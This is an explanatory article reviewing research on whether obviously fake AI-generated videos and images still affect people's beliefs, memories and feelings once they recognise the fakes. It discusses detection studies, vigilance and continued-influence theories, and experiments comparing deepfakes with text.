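# Do obviously fake AI videos and images still affect what people believe and remember?

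## What it means to recognise a fake, and how lasting influence is measured

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real or realistic person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Most deepfake researchers have studied how often viewers mistake the fake for real footage, and what they then believe. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) points out that a deepfake might also sway people who already know it is fake, although people often assume it won't.

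Fakes that hardly anyone believed existed before AI video. In June 2011 the government of Huili, a county in south-west China, published a photograph of three local officials inspecting a new road. They seemed to hover above the tarmac because someone had pasted them onto a picture of the highway. According to China Daily's *Official apology for doctored photo* (2011), the county opened a microblog account and apologised, and the photographer explained that he had combined pictures from the day of the inspection. Nash starts *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* with this episode and quotes a Chinese citizen's complaint that "even a rank amateur like myself" could spot the editing.

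The inspection did take place, though. The magazine Down To Earth reported that other photos showed the same three men on the road. Anyone who concluded from the clumsy montage that no officials had visited would have been wrong. Whether a picture is fake and whether the event happened are separate questions, and a researcher who wants to know how a fake affects people has to ask both.

### Flaws, content and labels

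Viewers can recognise a fake by its visible flaws, which in AI video include unnatural movement, extra limbs and inconsistent lighting. A forgery with such flaws is a crude fake, whatever tool made it. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) report showing US adults a seven-minute lesson about viruses in September 2023, either as filmed or with an AI-generated face, voice, or both. The deepfake artefacts made the lesson less credible, but viewers learned about as much from it. The lesson was true, so viewers had no reason to reject its content, but the result is a first hint that people can learn from a video they distrust.

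Viewers can also recognise a fake by its content. A fake is implausible if it shows something absurd or wholly out of character, however well made it is. Floating officials are physically impossible, while an out-of-character speech is suspicious only to someone who knows the speaker. In the experiment behind *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), 829 people read or watched either a politician's real speech or a forged one with a radical right-wing populist message. Participants struggled to tell the deepfake from the authentic video. Those who doubted it were more likely to do so because its content was far from reality than because they had noticed a glitch. Some deepfakes are not meant to convince anyone that the scene occurred. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* uses the word "foefakes" for unrealistic,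 negative deepfakes of this kind that mock an opponent in obviously fictional scenes.

Finally, someone can warn the viewer, either that a particular item is fake (a specific warning) or only that fakes exist (a generic warning). Both kinds depend on the viewer noticing, understanding and accepting the warning. When Nash printed a note on a doctored photo to say that it had been "Photoshopped", 27 of 32 pilot volunteers could repeat the gist afterwards. But he allows that some people may not have known the word, or may have thought the editor had only touched up the colours.

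These routes mix in practice. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed 75 people a specific warning followed by a deepfake, and 52 came to believe the video was fake. When asked why, 22 of the 52 mentioned the warning and 32 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. A study of labelled video is therefore also partly a study of flaws, unless the video has none.

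Researchers also differ in how they establish that participants recognised a fake. Nash had a separate group rate how convincing his photos were on a seven-point scale. His crudest forgery averaged 2.1, against 5.9 for the careful version and 6.3 for the genuine picture. These ratings show that the crude forgery was unconvincing, but not that each participant in the main experiment noticed. Clark and Lewandowsky used the more direct method of asking the participants themselves. However, even when warnings are assigned at random, people who believe them may be more sceptical or more attentive than people who don't, so an analysis of the believers alone no longer compares similar groups.

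### What a recognised fake might still change

In a hypothetical case, a labelled AI video shows a mayor pocketing an envelope of cash. The viewer might come to believe that the mayor took a bribe, or months later might remember having seen it on the news. The video might affect a judgement that depends on the event, such as whether the mayor is guilty of a crime or fit for office. Or the viewer might feel a little more disgust at the mayor while still being sure that nothing happened. Measuring belief, memory, judgement and feeling requires different questions, because a fake may affect one without affecting another.

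A fake can lead viewers to think badly of someone it never shows, such as the person accused by a fabricated witness in the experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. AI videos can also affect trust in other videos. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, those who had first watched clearly disclosed AI videos reported more doubt about the human-made videos that came next.

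Not all of these changes are clearly mistakes. Clark and Lewandowsky argue that people should discount a video they know to be fake when judging matters of fact, because it provides no evidence about reality. It is harder to judge whether a change in feeling is a mistake. A caricature is meant to change how its audience feels about its target, and a person who laughs at a foefake and likes the politician slightly less afterwards has made no factual error, though the politician may reasonably see this as harm.

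Psychologists have names for several ways in which false information can keep working on people who have had every chance to reject it.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency for a statement to seem more true after people encounter it repeatedly. The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A familiar claim is easier to take in than a new one, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

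The continued influence effect occurs when people keep using information in their reasoning after someone has retracted it or flagged it as false. It can happen without the information being repeated. For example, a juror shows the effect if they accept that a confession was forged but still use it when judging the defendant's guilt.

Source memory is memory for where information came from, including whether it was labelled as fake. It can fail even when a person remembers the content, so they may remember the mayor and the envelope but forget the label.

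Forgetting of that kind takes time. Nash rules it out as an explanation for his results because his participants answered moments after seeing the photo. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants also answered straight after the video. An immediate test can show that a fake affects people who know it is fake. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to question people again days or weeks later, and preferably also ask whether they still remember the warning.

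### The baseline and the size of an effect

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups and ask them all how likely it is that the invented mayor took a bribe, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

- People who watch the video without a warning average 2.0.
- People who watch it after a specific warning average 0.5.
- People who never see it average −0.1.

Within each group the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a measure of how far they typically lie from the group's average. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by that spread:

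d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Between unwarned and warned viewers, d is (2.0 − 0.5) / 1.5, or 1.0, so the warning had a large effect. Between warned viewers and people who never saw the video, d is (0.5 + 0.1) / 1.5, or 0.4, which measures the influence that remained despite the warning. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that the average warned viewer finds the bribe more likely than about 66 per cent of the people who never watched do. Small samples make this estimate very imprecise. With 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.4 would run from roughly zero to 0.8.

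If the people who never saw the video instead also average 0.5, because they expect mayors to take bribes, then the warned viewers believe what they would have believed anyway, and the fake has no remaining influence. Yet comparing warned with unwarned viewers still gives a d of 1.0. That comparison shows that a warning helps, but not whether the fake still has any influence. To measure that, a study needs a no-exposure baseline, meaning the answers of comparable people who never saw the fake content.

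According to Clark and Lewandowsky, earlier experiments on labelled deepfakes lacked a control. For two of their three experiments, they made a control clip, a real recording of the same confession scene in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. People who saw that clip rated the man's guilt at −0.40 in one experiment and −0.29 in the other, on the same −3 to +3 scale, where zero was labelled "impossible to say". The third experiment had no such control, and the scale's midpoint is an unreliable substitute, since people evidently lean one way or the other even without evidence.

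Nash compared his doctored photos with genuine photos of the same public events. This is a fair comparison between two pictures, but seeing a genuine photo is a slightly different baseline from seeing no photo. A genuine photo of a cheering crowd may itself lower people's estimates of how many protesters were there, in which case part of the gap between the groups would come from the genuine photo.

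### How well people now spot AI video

In a Verasight survey of 1,000 US adults in November 2025, 71 per cent had at least some confidence that they could recognise an AI-generated video. The results of tests of this ability are less reassuring.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Viewers recognised as fake 79 per cent of the clips that a tool had animated from a still image (image-to-video), 49 per cent of those in which a tool had extended footage beyond the edges of the original frame (outpainting), and 43 per cent of those made from a written prompt alone (text-to-video). They judged 64 per cent of the real clips to be real. There were only six clips for each technique, and the main tool differed between techniques, so the 79 per cent may be due more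 to a weak generator than to image-to-video itself.

Later results suggest the same. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, on muted five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Participants recognised 52.6 per cent of the clips from recent generators as fake, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent for two other collections built around manipulated or animated faces. The hardest clips to recognise came from an image-to-video system, a newer version of the LTX generator that Sarfraz and colleagues had used. Participants called 25.2 per cent of those clips fake, about the same as the 24.0 per cent of genuine clips they called fake.

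*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with 973 US adults. In November 2025 they judged everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney alongside matched human-made footage, and got 62.5 per cent right. The weakest quarter of participants had expected to score 59 per cent but scored 45 per cent, while the strongest quarter scored 82 per cent. Each person saw only 18 clips, so a good deal of the spread between these scores must be luck.

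In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers made 48,114 judgements on AI-generated clips of disasters, wars and other public events. They recognised 60.3 per cent as fake overall, but only 45.1 per cent for clips made with Kling and 40.7 per cent for those made with Seedance 2.0. For 633 clips, all five people who reviewed the clip thought it was real.

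A recognition rate means little alone, because someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake. Subtracting the share of real clips that the same viewers called AI-generated helps correct for this.

| Study | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% (mean of the techniques) | 36% | 21 points |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% | 25 points |
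| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 points |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 22.8% | 37.5 points |

Viewers can still tell the difference to some extent, and the reviewers who had seen thousands of clips did best. But in each test, viewers failed to flag between 38 and 48 per cent of the AI clips. Everyday recognition could be better, because all four tests removed the sound, which can contain clues. It could also be worse, because the tests told people to judge authenticity, which scrolling viewers have no particular reason to do. The downward trend in accuracy is less doubtful. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, accuracy often approaches chance as the generators improve.

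Crude fakes will continue to circulate because some generators are poor and some forgers are careless. Viewers caught 76.5 per cent of the clips that Shykula and colleagues made with Grok Imagine. But as visible flaws disappear, "obviously fake" increasingly has to mean that the content is absurd or that it is labelled as fake. Viewers can tell that a polished video of a president riding a whale is fake from what they know about the world. With a polished, labelled video of a mayor taking a bribe, they have only the label to weigh against what looks like ordinary evidence. Results from an experiment on one of these videos therefore don't automatically apply to the other.

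## The case that obvious fakes do little harm

If a known fake is no evidence about reality, as Clark and Lewandowsky argue, a sensible viewer should ignore it. After watching the clip of the mayor and the envelope, a viewer should multiply their earlier odds that the bribe happened by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clip is if the bribe happened than if it didn't. That ratio is about one for a clip known to be fake, so the odds stay about the same.

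This argument holds only if the viewer is sure the clip is fake. Suppose someone gave the bribe a 10 per cent chance beforehand and, after reading the label, is 90 per cent confident that the clip is fake. If a genuine clip would settle the matter, they should now put the chance of a bribe at 0.9 × 10 per cent plus 0.1 × 100 per cent, or 19 per cent. Their estimate has nearly doubled without any mistake in reasoning. The case for harmlessness is therefore strongest for absurd fakes, such as a video of a president riding a whale, because hardly anyone would give them a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. It is weaker for a plausible clip whose label the viewer only mostly trusts.

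### Mercier's account of vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that real viewers mostly do reason this sensibly. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, and that people have built-in mechanisms of "open vigilance" for deciding what to believe and whom to trust.

Part of the argument is evolutionary. *Why people are not as gullible as we think* summarises it: "Language could not have evolved if we were easily exploited by dishonest messages." If speakers could routinely exploit listeners, listeners would do better to stop listening. People do listen, and benefit from it, so they must have some way of filtering what they hear.

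The most basic filter is what Mercier calls plausibility checking, or comparing a message with what one already knows. In the interview *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, he gives the example of a child, who will be highly suspicious of a person claiming to be 200 years old. Children also consider the source, such as whether a speaker is competent in the subject. Mercier thinks that as our species got better at telling good messages from bad, it could safely become more open to influence. He rejects the view that people start out gullible and grow more resistant as they get smarter.

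Viewers immediately see that an implausible fake is unlikely to be real, and visible flaws give them a reason to distrust whoever posted the clip. A polished, plausible video raises neither doubt, even when it has a label.

The evolutionary argument implies that listeners benefit from communication on the whole, but not that a message they reject has no effect on them. A small lingering influence from rejected messages would hardly have outweighed the benefits of language.

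### Why fears about AI misinformation may be overblown

Communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, together with Mercier, applied this outlook to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). The paper challenged predictions that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them, and a small group of very active users consumed most. On tailoring, they point out that AI does not reduce the cost of reaching people, and that personalised political advertising has had small effects at best. On quality, they note that forgers could already make convincing pictures with Photoshop, and that many didn't bother. Because misleading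 content is rare, they calculate that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance towards it. They suspect that the alarm comes partly from the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that others are easier to influence than they are. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

Two years and many elections later, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reached much the same conclusion, that "people are not gullible, and mass persuasion is difficult". They cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at spotting false news and erred towards doubting true news. They also cite a field experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months and found minimal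 effects. They argue that the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes claims more believable, may not carry over well from the laboratory. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more but Democrats believe them less, and the effect disappears when people distrust the source.

They also treat video as a kind of testimony. They argue that a poor-quality clip from an old smartphone will have far more impact if the BBC shares it than a sharp one from an ordinary social media account, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can hardly improve the reputation of whoever posts a clip, even if it improves the picture.

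In their 2025 paper, Simon and Altay concede that making realism easier to achieve probably helps producers of misinformation more than it helps newsrooms, which have reputations to lose. They also expect polished AI content to replace some crude fabrications, now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days to make. They call it an open question whether the added realism makes such content more persuasive, or less believable because it looks too perfect.

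Simon and Altay's argument about quality makes it hard to claim that crude fakes in particular do little harm. They say that crude manipulations thrive because they are "good enough" for consumers, who want a story that supports their side and care little about how well it is made. "High-quality false information is not even needed", they write. If that is right, visible flaws don't protect people who want to believe, and some people share dubious stories without much belief in them. Simon and Altay give a reason to think that all misinformation has modest effects, but they don't show that an obvious fake has smaller effects than a good one.

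### Many political deepfakes aren't meant to deceive

Another argument that obvious fakes do little harm starts from what people make. Researchers at Purdue University built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database to collect deepfakes and simpler manipulations that had reached the public. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe the project in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. The researchers began collecting in June 2023 and included cases going back to 2017, starting from news reports and English-language social media posts and following the links. For each item, coders record whether the person sharing it presented it as real or fake, whether it has visible flaws such as extra fingers, and what its maker apparently wanted to achieve. An item can have several goals, including satire, entertainment, education, reputational harm and political interference.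 Walker and her co-authors acknowledge that coding a goal requires subjective inference.

Some of the same researchers then examined 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election. In Tech Policy Press, they sorted the items by whether each was realistic and whether it flattered its subject. The counts below assume 69 classified cases because that total fits the published percentages.

| Type | Description | Share | Cases |
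|---|---|---|---|
| Fanfake | Unrealistic, positive | 43.5% | 30 |
| Foefake | Unrealistic, negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Darkfake | Realistic, negative | 11.6% | 8 |
| Glowfake | Realistic, positive | 10.1% | 7 |

Of the deepfakes studied, 78.3 per cent were unrealistic, and only about one in nine was the realistic smear that most people associate with the word "deepfake". Newer AI tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce such smears. The researchers say that some of the deepfakes were satire and that others advocated a cause or taught viewers about deepfakes, but they break the figures down by realism and tone, not by purpose, so the 78.3 per cent doesn't measure how much was satire.

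It also doesn't measure what circulates online. A realistic forgery that fooled everybody would never enter the database as a fake, and journalists had no reason to report on thousands of forgettable joke images. The researchers didn't ask viewers whether they recognised the items as fake. Still, the result is a useful corrective to the impression the word "deepfakes" gives. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, along with people in India who make such content. They found that the term had an outsized influence on the kind of misuse fact-checkers and officials expected and the countermeasures they prioritised.

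Most political deepfakes are openly fictional, but the election study suggests that unrealistic ones may still work through humour, emotion and cultural reference. Several fanfakes showed Trump with P'Nut, a pet squirrel whose killing by animal control officers had become a cause among opponents of government overreach. The association could help Trump even if no voter believed the scenes were real.

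### Synthetic video against text and audio

Experiments that present the same falsehood in different formats have mostly found smaller differences between formats than experts' worries would suggest. Experts tend to regard video as the most dangerous format. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.91 for audio, 5.74 for images and 5.57 for text. They ranked text first only for health.

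The largest of these studies is Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). In autumn 2020, they showed a representative sample of Americans a social media feed of real political stories. (Their preprint gives 5,750 participants, and a later university summary gives 5,724.) Some participants' feeds also contained an invented scandal in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say something damaging. The researchers hired a professional Warren impersonator and presented the scandal as a deepfake video, as audio, as a text headline or as a comedy skit that revealed the impersonation. Other participants saw a real attack ad or no scandal at all.

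Nieman Lab quotes the preprint's results. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, gives somewhat lower figures for the version the journal accepted.

| Format | Mean belief that it was real, out of 5 (preprint) | Share deceived (preprint) | Share deceived (later figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 3.22 | 47% | 42% |
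| Audio | 3.34 | 48% | 44% |
| Text headline | 3.30 | 43% | 42% |
| Skit | 2.57 | 30% | not given |

Video was no better than text at convincing people that the scandal was real, but the results for feelings are less clear. On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people who saw the deepfake felt 4.53 points colder towards Warren than people who saw no scandal, while those who read the text headline felt only about 1.6 points colder. The 2.94-point gap between video and text just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but this doesn't show that video and text affect feelings equally.

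In a second task, the same participants sorted eight news clips into real and fake and got 55 per cent right. Their success depended heavily on content. Among those who saw each clip, 89 per cent identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation before the election as fake, but only 21 per cent identified one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax. Lucas concludes that the more controversial a faked event is, the less credible it becomes, "diminishing its potential to cause political scandal to begin with". This is plausibility checking, and it fits the earlier finding that people doubt political deepfakes more for what the politician says than for glitches. But the deepfakes also differed in style, setting and quality, which may explain some of the gap.

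For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, the Irish researchers Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make the best political deepfakes he could with tools he found online. The 443 participants each read true stories and one invented scandal about either Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading it as text only, 14 per cent after homemade audio or video, and 25 per cent after a video made with a paid service.

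The effects on voting were inconsistent. The paid-for video reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23 per cent and the audio version by 31 per cent, according to Hedrih, although the paper's abstract puts the largest fall at 20 per cent. Willingness to vote for McDonald did not change. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. The voting results support this conclusion, but the memory results support it less well. Stronger support comes from an earlier experiment by Murphy's group, in which deepfake clips of non-existent film remakes and plain text descriptions of them produced similar rates of false memory, according to Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants*.

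When the researchers later asked which stories were false, 76 to 78 per cent of participants identified the fake. Participants had answered the memory question right after each story, so the false memories may all have come from the quarter or so who never identified the fake, or some may have come from people who recognised it only when asked.

The follow-up a week later, with 300 people, comes closer to testing whether a fake still affects people who know it is fake. The researchers had already told participants that the scandal was invented. They then showed them both invented scandals, only one of which each person had encountered before, and found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. This is probably the best evidence for harmlessness in this group of studies, though the deepfakes were plausible rather than absurd. A researcher's explanation of the deception is also a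 more thorough correction than a caption on a social media post, and 300 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared formats for two false stories, one that a missile had struck the missing airliner MH370 and one that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed to a peace deal. In December 2023, 982 US adults read mock news articles that presented each story as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context. For the MH370 story, format made no difference to credibility. For the Ukraine story, the video was more credible than text alone, and the AI images were rarely more credible than either. Fact-checks lowered credibility about equally in every format. The study did not test deepfake video, although people sometimes cite it as evidence about deepfakes. It shows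 that AI stills from 2023 added little to the credibility of a false story, and that real footage with a false caption sometimes added more.

*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) found in two experiments that audiovisual disinformation was no more credible than the same message in text, and that deepfakes were less credible than simpler edits with a similar anti-immigration message. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) found edited video no more credible than text or still images, with samples of 874 and 733. The International Panel on the Information Environment concluded from a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants that AI's most immediate persuasive risk comes from text, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text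 Falsehoods*.

At least one study is a substantial exception. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested several messages on 2,085 people and found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Dan measured reputation, whereas most of the null results concern credibility. This finding and the thermometer readings for Warren suggest that video may affect feelings about a person more than belief in the event.

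### The cost to satire

Even if obvious fakes have some effect, restricting them has downsides. Officials and campaigns now use absurd synthetic media openly. The White House has shared images of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a foefake to attack Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom. Emmanuel Macron posted deepfakes of himself as a rapper and a beauty influencer to promote an AI summit. The researchers who classified the election deepfakes warn in Tech Policy Press that a blanket campaign against deepfakes would treat satire like a malicious attack by a foreign power and could infringe on legitimate political expression.

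Satirists exaggerate partly so that nobody mistakes their work for factual reporting. A rule that treats absurd fakes as no safer than realistic ones removes a reason to make the fiction obvious. Warnings can also do harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier worry that excessive alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news and draw attention away from other abuses, such as non-consensual pornography.

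The argument that obvious fakes do little harm applies only to what viewers believe, because a fabricated sexual image can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake. Satire is also an awkward example for anyone who says that recognised fakes have no effect, since satirists hope to change how people feel about a politician.

### What the view predicts

Most of these experiments tested whether people took a fake for real, or whether video was more effective than text. They don't show how a fake affects someone who recognises it as fake. A fake video can also do harm without being more effective than text, given that a text headline about Warren deceived 42 per cent of its readers. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment in which 802 people saw a deepfake, a cruder edit or a real video in a false context, all with the same politician and the same false message. The deepfake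 and the crude edit had low credibility but still caused a misperception, and the deepfake made people think worse of the politician. This doesn't prove that recognised fakes mislead, because a minority may have believed the clip even though its average credibility was low.

A better test compares people who recognised a fake with a no-exposure baseline. If obvious fakes really do little harm, such tests should come out roughly as follows:

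- Repeating an absurd claim should leave it about as unbelievable as before, since each encounter fails the same plausibility check. Any gain from repetition should go mainly to claims that could be true.
- People who accept that a video is fake should judge the person in it much as people do who never watched it. Any remaining influence should come from viewers who missed or doubted the label.
- A crude or absurd picture of a public event should not change what people remember about the event, unless they took the picture for real.
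- A politician's reputation should recover once people disbelieve the fake. Slightly cooler feelings after an obvious caricature would be compatible with the view, but a lasting belief that the politician had done what the fake showed would not.
- Forgetting the label should matter little for an absurd fake, because a president on a whale is as implausible in memory as on the screen. For a polished video of a bribe, Mercier's account gives no assurance about what happens once the viewer has forgotten the label.

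## The case that recognising a fake does not cancel its effect

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video spread online in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his people to surrender. It was a crude fake that probably fooled few viewers, and Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation". Clark and Lewandowsky use the episode to distinguish two ways a deepfake can influence people. It can fool them, or it can influence them even after they have been warned that it is fake.

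Two arguments support taking the second route seriously. The first is that people who know a video is fake still fail to leave it out of their reasoning, so it shifts what they believe about the world. The second is that the fake leaves their factual beliefs unchanged but affects something else, such as how they feel about a politician or what they are willing to excuse. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other.

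### Gilbert's claim that understanding involves believing

Mercier thinks that people check a message against what they know before they accept it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued the reverse, that people accept an idea as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, trace this view to Spinoza. They attribute to Descartes the more familiar view that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it.

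They compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian tags fiction in one colour and non-fiction in another, so a book without a tag has clearly not been checked. A Spinozan librarian saves work by tagging only fiction, but a new novel then looks like non-fiction until someone tags it.

Both systems give the same answers once the librarian has finished, so to tell them apart, the researchers interrupted people who were still working out what was false. In the first experiment, 35 students read invented translations of supposedly Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". After most of them, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button. In the second experiment, 20 women watched videos of men smiling and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. A similar task interrupted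 some trials.

| Correct answers in the later memory test | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Translations marked true | 55% | 58% |
| Translations marked false | 55% | 35% |
| Smiles marked sincere | 60% | 65% |
| Smiles marked insincere | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made people worse at remembering what was false, but not what was true. The test with smiles is closer to labelled video, because the label sometimes came before the picture. Women who already knew that a smile was insincere made the same mistakes as those who found out afterwards. But the analysis covered only 18 women, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from an early label.

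In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged new statements about it. They correctly rejected 83.1 per cent of the false statements they hadn't seen before, but only 75.5 per cent of those they had speed-read a few seconds earlier. They did better when they had judged a statement the first time instead of speed-reading it, which suggests that judging a claim on first sight might help.

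In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) studied consequential decisions rather than memory. Participants played trial judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other sound milder. Participants who had to search for digits while reading gave average sentences of 11.15 years for the first crime and 5.83 years for the second. Those without the digit task gave 7.03 and 6.03 years, a gap of one year instead of more than five.

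On this account, a recognised fake is most likely to affect people who watch it while doing something else, and should have little effect on those who stop to think "that didn't happen".

### What later experiments did to the theory

Gilbert's result depends on the kind of statement. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used short descriptions of people and reproduced it for statements that say little about a person when false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work". They didn't reproduce it for "this person is liberal", probably because someone who learns that this is false can remember the person as conservative. A warning on a fake bribe video is like the barefoot example, because viewers learn that the scene is invented but get nothing to remember in its place.

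Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that background knowledge matters too. Their participants behaved as Gilbert would expect with claims they knew little about, such as that toothpaste contains sulphur, but not with claims they knew more about, such as that soft soap is edible. The mayor with the envelope is roughly like the first kind of claim, and the president on the whale is like the second.

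A more basic criticism is that Gilbert's memory scores mix remembering with guessing. Suppose people remember the label on a statement with probability *d*, whichever label it was, and otherwise guess "true" with probability *g*. Leaving aside statements they have forgotten altogether, their scores would be:

correct on true statements = d + (1 − d) × g

correct on false statements = d + (1 − d) × (1 − g)

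Suppose people remember whether a statement was labelled true or false with probability *d*, and otherwise guess "true" with probability *g*. If *d* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.7, they get 82 per cent of the true statements right but only 58 per cent of the false ones, although they remember both labels equally well. If an interruption cuts *d* to 0.1, the scores fall to 73 and 37 per cent. Accuracy drops more than twice as much for the false statements, even though nobody has automatically believed anything. Guessing "true" is also sensible, since most of what people hear is true.

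Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that when students misidentified statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, and that interrupted students took no longer to answer. But people may guess differently about a statement they recognise than about a new one.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) used a statistical model that estimates memory and guessing separately. Their participants read trivia from three speakers, one who always told the truth, one who always said false things and one who did both. Participants who knew this in advance remembered the truthful and the untruthful speaker's statements equally well. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, ran a larger test with 208 people. Participants saw claims about invented brands, some with a green thumbs-up badge for "true" and some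 with a red thumbs-down for "false". If people mentally tag only falsehoods, they should remember "true" badges less well, because they would confuse claims marked true with claims that nobody has checked. Participants remembered both badges equally well, whether most of the claims they saw were true or false.

The answers an experiment allows can also affect whether people appear biased towards belief. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people lean towards belief early on if they must choose between true and false, but not if they can say they are undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, then adapted Gilbert's procedure for 82 students, who watched silent clips of people talking and learned whether each speaker was lying. The students who had to answer "truth" or "lie" favoured "truth" for the interrupted clips. Those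 who could also answer "unsure" did not, even though they used that option for only 10 per cent of their answers.

The theory still has defenders. The philosophical paper *Belief* argues that people use information they took in while distracted as premises for further reasoning, as they would a belief. However, the review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* collects evidence that people also reject false information spontaneously. The strong claim that people must believe whatever they understand therefore looks doubtful. This is only modestly reassuring about fakes, because a viewer who ends up unsure about a video of a mayor taking a bribe hasn't rejected it and may still think the mayor somewhat less honest.

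### False information can sway attentive people

The first argument depends only on the finding that people use information they know is false, not on Gilbert's mechanism. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) reports that finding in participants who were not distracted.

They turned the 1993 crime reports into recordings for students in Brussels. A man and a woman took turns reading, and participants knew which of them was reading true information and which was reading false statements taken from unrelated reports. Each report contained seven false statements, which made the crime sound either worse or milder. The 74 participants in the analysis then judged the offender's sentence, dangerousness and likelihood of reoffending, among other things.

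Participants were harsher on the offender whose crime the false statements made sound worse. The effect was about the same for undistracted participants (d = 0.57) and distracted ones (d = 0.48). This contradicts Gilbert's claim that attention protects people, but it increases the practical concern, because even people who listened carefully and knew which voice to ignore did not fully ignore it.

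Participants also misremembered false statements as true, so some of the influence probably came from people forgetting which statements to ignore, rather than using statements they knew were false. The researchers compared two kinds of false information with each other, without a no-exposure baseline, so neither figure measures the effect of one kind alone.

One of their later experiments found a weaker bias when the statements came as a list instead of a story. In a coherent story, the false parts help explain the true ones, which may make the false parts harder to remove. *Processing of veracity cues* likewise reports that people more often mistook statements marked false for true ones in narratives of events, even when the markings varied in clarity. A fake video can also tell a story, such as one showing a mayor, an envelope and a nervous glance at the door. But nobody in these experiments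 watched a fake video, so the results give a reason to expect an effect without estimating its size.

### Learning false facts from fiction

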